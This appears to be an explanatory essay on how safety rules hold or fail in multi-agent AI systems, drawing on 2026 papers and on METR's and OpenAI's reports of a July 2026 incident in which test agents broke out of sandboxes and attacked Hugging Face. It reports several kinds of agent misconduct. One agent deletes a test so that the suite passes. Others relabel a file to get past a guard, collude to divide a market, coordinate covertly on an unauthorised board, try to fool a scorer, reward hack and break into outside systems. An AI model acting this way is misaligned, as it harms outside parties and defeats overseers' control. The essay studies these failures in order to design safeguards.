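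Small error rates add up in a group. If ten agents each read a situation correctly 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all ten get it right only about 60 per cent of the time. Agents built on the same model will probably make many of the same errors, so they may agree more often than that, including on wrong readings.

The models did worst, with a median accuracy of 75 per cent, on stories in which someone punishes bystanders for not punishing a violator. This could be a problem for groups that rely on their members to enforce the rules. Models newer than the five tested would probably score higher. But the test measured only whether models understand norms, and an agent that understands a norm can still break it.

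### Rules that weaken as agents pass on work

A rule can change as agents pass it along, even if every agent would have read the original correctly. Suppose a user asks a team of agents to repair a login system and forbids them to delete any files outside its folder, "auth". One agent summarises the instructions for the next, and "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files". The next agent deletes a failing test outside the folder, and all the remaining tests pass. That agent has followed the instructions it received, and the final report that all tests pass is true, even though the deletion broke the user's rule.

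*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this *constraint drift*, meaning that a safety rule loses its practical force as agents work. Summaries are only one cause. An agent with permission only to read a file may pass on the task in a way that lets the next agent edit the file. Private data may move through internal messages or requests to outside tools. Logs may record an action without the evidence that it was allowed. Training can also reward agents for apparent successes achieved by weakening a rule.

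Drift undermines any guarantee based on a shared rule, because the agents may no longer be following the same one. It is also hard to detect from the final result. Li and colleagues illustrate this with 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems in healthcare, finance, law and business. They calculated how many runs would leak private information in each place under different safeguards:

| Safeguard | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory |
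|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% |
| Check on every message, memory entry and answer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

Even with the filter, more than two-thirds of the runs leaked information internally, but a company that inspected only the final answers would think the filter had almost solved the problem.

The calculation used recordings, so it can't show how agents would have reacted when a check removed part of a message. The central claim about drift is that rules change when agents summarise or delegate, but the calculation doesn't measure how often this happens, and the evidence here consists of examples.

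Li and colleagues propose keeping safety rules outside the agents' conversation. Each rule gets a version number, a scope, an expiry date and a test that a program can run, and a digital signature reveals any alteration. Before an agent deletes a file or sends data to an outside service, software checks the action against the current rules. The software would stop the agent from deleting the login test even if the agent's summary of its instructions seemed to allow it.

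The most obvious objection is that many rules don't translate into such tests. No program can decide whether an agent is complying with "be careful with this data". Li and colleagues reply that only rules that decide whether a critical action may go ahead need a formal version, and that people can handle some of the rest. They also concede that a check may miss an action's side effects. For example, it may let through a harmless-looking command that also deletes a file.

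### Sellers that divide a market

An anti-collusion rule is hard to write because it concerns several agents' combined choices. Economists study such choices in a *Cournot market*, where firms choose at the same time how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.

Suppose two firms can both make two products at no cost, and each product sells for 100 minus the total quantity of that product on the market. If the firms compete, each makes about 33 units of each product, the price is about 33, and each firm earns about 2,222. If each instead makes 50 units of one product and leaves the other to its rival, the price rises to 50 and each firm earns 2,500. Customers then pay about 50% more per unit and get fewer goods. The harm comes from the two firms' choices together rather than from either choice alone, so the firms could divide the market without either one taking an action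 that a rule about individual output would obviously forbid.

Earlier research found that firms run by language models can learn to divide a market without being told to and without talking to each other. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to prevent this. They used six pairings of models, three with the same model and three with different ones, and ran each condition 90 times.

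In one condition, the firms' instructions contained a fixed written prohibition of collusion. In another, the firms faced an institution with a public rulebook that set out which conduct led to which penalty and how a firm could return to good standing. One program checked the market results for signs of collusion, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the quantities firms chose.

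Without any rule, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Under the institution, five of 90 runs (5.6 per cent) did. The average level of collusion fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the paper's scale. The written prohibition alone brought no reliable improvement.

Unlike a shield, the institution leaves prohibited choices open but makes them less profitable. It therefore suits harms that nobody can recognise from a single action, though it can't rule them out. It also depends on detection. The penalties and the final scores were both based on market outcomes, so firms that learned to collude without the usual signs might have escaped the penalties and looked competitive in the results too.

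### A written rule that worked as well as a guard

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) argues against a simple ranking of enforced rules above written ones. In the main experiment, a planning agent at an organisation called Alpha holds a confidential file. The agent can give the work to a specialist inside Alpha or to a more attractive one at another organisation, Beta. It may send the file to Beta only with approval or after an authorised removal of sensitive content. The agent earns 10 points for using Beta's specialist, 9 if it gets approval first, and between 2 and 10 for staying inside Alpha.

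A quarter of the scenarios contain a loophole. An ordinary step, such as relabelling the file, changes its visible permission to "allowed", although the original restriction still applies. Each form of governance went through 384 runs with four models:

| Governance | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 7.0% | 90.9% |
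| Detailed written rule | 0% | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the file's history | 0% | 95.6% |

The guard that checked labels worked as designed, but the agent could change the labels, and this loophole accounted for all 22 violations under that guard. In one run, the agent noticed that the guard would block a file transfer, relabelled the file and then sent it.

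The detailed written rule and the guard that checked the file's history both prevented every violation. Agents with the written rule never attempted a forbidden transfer. Agents under the guard attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 runs, and the guard stopped them each time. In 44 of those runs, the agent then found a permitted way to finish the task. The written rule would probably fail first with a model that follows instructions less well, while the guard would still work as long as its records were correct.

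The experiment doesn't support a general preference for written rules. The detailed rule identified the loophole by stating that relabelling doesn't lift a restriction, and the agents' instructions for the weaker guard specified which label it checked. Abdullah X acknowledges that the experiment therefore compares combinations of information and enforcement. In practice, someone writing a rule may not know which loopholes to name.

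The absence of violations in 384 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 per cent. The weaker guard's failures depended heavily on the model, with DeepSeek V3.2 causing 18 of the 22. The experiment represents several agents, but only the planning agent is a working language model. The rule is never summarised or handed over, so constraint drift has little chance to occur.

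The poor result for the written rule against collusion is compatible with this one. In Abdullah X's experiment, a violation is a single recognisable act by one agent, and asking for approval loses the agent only one point out of ten. In the Cournot market, firms would have had to judge a pattern of joint behaviour and keep giving up profit to comply. Written rules probably work best when agents can easily tell what counts as a violation and have a good alternative.

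Telling agents about a rule can also have effects its author didn't intend. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and software limited each request to 30. When the agents were trying to maximise everyone's total benefit and didn't know the limit, those that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30 in two of 256 cases. When they could see the limit, they did so in 16. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero.

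Agents could interpret the goal in more than one way. With no limit in place, agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini used the shared computing power less efficiently when told to maximise the total benefit than when told to maximise their own. Some reasoned that a shared goal justified asking for what the whole system needed, and several did so at once. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis for a later study.

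### When agents gain from talking

Restricting communication would have prevented many favours, but it can make agents worse at their work. According to *Great Minds Think Alike* (2026), agents that can't exchange messages often plan separately and miscoordinate. The paper's remedy is a store of short cooperation rules that agents look up as they act. A language model first scores the agents' decisions jointly to find out which rules are needed. This pooling happens in advance, as it does with traffic laws for robots.

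Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* that agents should pool their findings while they work. Agents that run in parallel waste time waiting for each other or repeating each other's work. In the proposed system, agents take tasks from a common queue and publish what they find in a shared record, so each can build on the others' progress. Mao and colleagues report that this lets agents complete long tasks faster and more accurately.

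*CoAct*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, combines shared information with a rule about when agents may act alone. Agents may search, read and calculate independently, and they write short notes in a shared memory about anything relevant. Before an action that changes something outside the conversation, such as a customer's booking, they must choose it together. In tests on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and customer assistance, these agents did better than a single agent and than several agents that didn't communicate. They also did better than agents that talked without a fixed structure, and used less text.

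But beyond small teams, adding agents or using a more capable model sometimes failed to improve performance. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) suggests this is partly because agents gain from communication only when they contribute different evidence. Communication helped with questions that require facts about several subjects and with competition mathematics, where agents can try different solutions. It brought no measurable gain when agents had nothing new to tell each other. The paper's system therefore chooses which agents should talk and switches off those that aren't contributing.

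Comparisons like these can exaggerate the value of a way of organising agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that a team often has more tools, text or computing time than the single agent it competes with. The team may then do better because it has more information, regardless of how well its members coordinate.

Agents that choose an action together can pick combinations that separate permissions wouldn't allow, but they protect only the interests that someone raises in the decision. If Alice and Bob had to agree before editing the settings file, both would probably approve the change, and the absent team would have no vote.

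## When agents break the rules together: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys their traffic laws. A designer can make some allowance for a few that disobey, but here hundreds broke the same rules at about the same time.

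Two reports from August 2026 describe the incident. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written by two of its members and one member of the AI safety group Redwood Research. The other is a technical report by OpenAI.

### The rules and the impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each received a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain secret data, called a flag. According to METR, the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking another company was outside the task.

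OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without direct access to the internet. Like a shield, it is meant to make forbidden actions impossible. But all the sandboxes got software from the same internal service, and agents discovered they could leave notes for each other there. OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

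Many agents could not succeed within the rules. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's terms, the rules were not a useful law for agents with impossible tasks, because they left no permitted way to reach the goal.

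### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours, they had a method that produced the right flag for any task.

They hesitated to use it because they believed that the scorer would also read a record of their work and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. This belief came from the published ExploitGym paper. They spent days looking for ways to fool the check. METR understands that OpenAI's version did not include it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

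Pooling their knowledge didn't correct this mistake, probably because the agents were all relying on the same paper. When others began to post on the board, the agent that started it also wrongly concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, although it had given them the idea.

On 11 July, an agent reported a way to get data out of Hugging Face's systems. Participation in the attack among agents on the board then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. METR based these figures on 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July.

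### What the agents wanted

METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
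| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. METR concludes that learning about the scorer was the main reason for the attack on Hugging Face, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to find or steal solutions. METR acknowledges that the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent could search old records for either an answer or clues about scoring.

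METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was out of scope, so they probably considered it cheating, although an earlier article in Fortune (2026) suggested that they may not have. One of them reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and a few that limited what they did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it.

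It is also unclear how unusual the incident was. OpenAI calls it an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But it also reports that agents were communicating without authorisation through improvised message boards as early as May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents using such a board, but the staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings.

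METR could not investigate the earlier boards because OpenAI had limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says that the report marks every important omission. A larger problem is that the records were too long for three people to read, so METR left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. This model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, so METR warns that its account of the agents' reasoning may be too charitable.

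### Laws that agents have no reason to break

The computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin objected to social laws because an agent may gain by breaking a law that the others keep. If all the other robots wait their turn at a crossing, one that doesn't wait gets through sooner. A designer who builds every robot can make them all obey, but a company competing with others may prefer a robot that pushes in.

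In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) agrees that agents from different designers may have reason to disobey. He proposes *stable social laws*, which no agent has a reason to break as long as the others keep them. He assumes that agents are cautious, meaning they judge each action by its worst possible result.

Suppose two agents each choose between A, B, C and D. These payoffs for agent 2 fit Tennenholtz's example:

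| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C | Agent 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The designer wants to guarantee each agent a payoff of 1, but telling each agent exactly what to do makes cheating attractive. If the law requires both to play A, agent 2 knows what agent 1 will do and can earn 2 by playing D. If the law requires agent 1 to play B, agent 2 can earn 2 by playing C.

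Tennenholtz's solution is to forbid only C and D. Agent 2 then doesn't know whether agent 1 will play A or B, so either forbidden action could leave it with 0. Each permitted action guarantees it 1, so a cautious agent obeys. Agent 1 has the same reason to obey.

In general, let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the permitted sets and *U*₂ agent 2's payoff. Agent 2 has no reason to break the law if no forbidden action *t*′ has a better worst case than its best permitted action:

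$$\min_{s \in R_1} U_2(s,t') \;\leq\; \max_{t \in R_2}\, \min_{s \in R_1} U_2(s,t)$$

The same must hold for agent 1. Tennenholtz also requires all of an agent's permitted actions to guarantee it the same payoff, since an agent would have no reason to choose one that guaranteed less. He proves that some games have no stable law. He also proves that finding a stable law is NP-complete in general.

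The law in the example is stable only because agent 2 can't predict agent 1's choice. If agent 1 announces that it will play A, agent 2 can safely switch to D. If agent 2 cares about its average payoff, it doesn't need to be certain. When it expects agent 1 to play A 60 per cent of the time, D earns it 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, more than it gets by obeying. Sharing information about intended actions can therefore undermine a stable law. Copies of one model might be able to predict each other's choices without exchanging messages.

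### Why the test gave agents little reason to obey

An agent with an impossible ExploitGym task would fail if it obeyed the rule, and would also fail if it cheated and the scorer caught it. A cautious agent that compares only the worst cases therefore has no reason to prefer either choice. An agent that cares about its average score does better by cheating if cheating has any chance of success.

Training had probably strengthened this incentive. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards by copying a hidden answer or by taking control of systems outside their task. A better test might reward agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. Someone would then have to check these reports, because agents could otherwise call any difficult task impossible.

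Self-interest doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk because the results would help others. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried about giving up its chance to pass, but agreed after others pressed it. Many of these volunteers already believed the scorer would reject them, so they thought they had little to lose. Deducting points would probably not deter an agent that expects to fail anyway or puts the group's success above its own.

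### Laws that survive some disobedience

If a designer can't make every agent obey, the law should still work when some don't. The computer scientists Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge call a set of norms, or normative system, *k-robust* if it still achieves its purpose when any *k* or fewer agents disobey.

For a single joint action, this extends the product condition. Let *A*ᵢ be the set of all actions that agent *i* could physically take, and let *D* be the set of agents that disobey. The law is *k*-robust if

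$$\prod_{i \notin D} R_i \times \prod_{i \in D} A_i \subseteq S \quad \text{for every } D \text{ with at most } k \text{ agents}$$

With *k* = 0, this is the ordinary product condition. "Keep right" is 0-robust but not 1-robust, because two robots collide if just one of them goes left.

Robustness usually costs the obedient agents some freedom. Suppose five bank branches share a balance of 100, with a quota of 20 each. A branch that ignores its quota can pay out at most 30, because it keeps no more cash than that. To tolerate two such branches, the bank needs a quota *q* for which

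$$2 \times 30 + 3q \leq 100$$

The quota then can't exceed about 13.3, so every branch can pay out a third less than it otherwise could. To tolerate three violators, the bank has to lower the quota to 5. It can't tolerate four, because together they could pay out 120.

The calculation works only because the branches hold limited cash. If a branch could pay out any amount, a single violator could overdraw the account. The sandboxes were supposed to impose a similar limit on OpenAI's agents, whatever the agents tried to do, but failed to contain them.

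### Ten agents that make the same mistake

Being able to tolerate two violators helps most if agents disobey independently of each other. Suppose there are ten agents, and each disobeys with probability 0.05. If their decisions are independent, the probability of three or more violators is

$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{10}{j}\, 0.05^{\,j}\, 0.95^{\,10-j} \approx 0.012$$

Suppose instead that the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes. They all obey in 95 per cent of cases and all disobey in the other 5 per cent. The system fails with probability 0.05, about four times as often as before. The expected number of violators is 0.5 in both cases, so testing agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

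Making the system more tolerant doesn't help with the copies:

| Violators the system can tolerate | Probability of failure, independent agents | Probability of failure, identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.00006 | 0.05 |

If the system can't tolerate a single violator, copies are safer than independent agents, because ten independent agents have ten separate chances to break the rules. The reverse is true once the system can tolerate two violators.

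Safeguards, like a self-driving car's sensors, also protect less if they share a weakness. OpenAI concludes that security controls need to overlap and be independent. During the incident, the shared software service gave agents a place to exchange messages and a route to the internet. METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol to review the records carries a similar risk, since the reviewer may overlook the same things as the agents it reviews.

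### How communication spreads disobedience

Communication can be worse than having identical copies, because it can make each agent more likely to disobey. Suppose again that each of ten agents starts a violation with probability 0.05. This time, once one agent does so and tells the others, each of them joins with probability 0.9. The probability that at least one agent starts is about 0.40, as in the first row of the table, and at least two others then almost certainly join. A system that tolerates two violators therefore fails about 40 per cent of the time, eight times as often as with silent copies.

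The attack on Hugging Face spread in much the same way. One agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others, and agents that reached the board during the attack joined very quickly. The board also let the agents do things they couldn't do alone. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long time to work.

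The agents coordinated the work through their own norms. They used words such as "hold" and "veto" and named owners for shared resources. In one case, an agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent dropped it. The norms didn't always work. One agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none arrived.

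Some agents came to treat the board as an authority. One agent had obtained login details for an outside service. It noted that nothing on the board prohibited using them and concluded that it was free to explore. Such an agent could follow the group's norms while breaking the rules of its task.

Agents could also impersonate each other on the board, since anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally did this and triggered an unwanted action, others began signing important messages cryptographically. The signatures proved that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender was right or had authority to give orders.

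### Communication or common causes?

The agents had much in common before they exchanged any messages. About 95 per cent of those in the attack ran on the same internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Most of the agents on the board faced tasks that no model had solved. They also came up with similar ideas independently. Another group had started a board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it. Many of the agents would therefore probably have tried to cheat without the board, though far fewer could have attacked Hugging Face.

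The 90 per cent participation rate also doesn't show how readily agents in general break rules. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and those already looking for a way to cheat were the most likely to find the board. If the total was 20,000, only 6 per cent used the board and 3.5 per cent joined the attack. Safety-testing each agent separately might have shown a low rate of violations without showing that the violators could find and help each other.

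To separate the effects of communication from those of common causes, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a board. METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. METR has called for investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, but acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

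OpenAI has since tested how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when agents ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The experiments didn't vary whether agents could communicate, so they can't show how much the board contributed. They do suggest that one change to a setup shared by hundreds of agents could make all of them more likely to comply.
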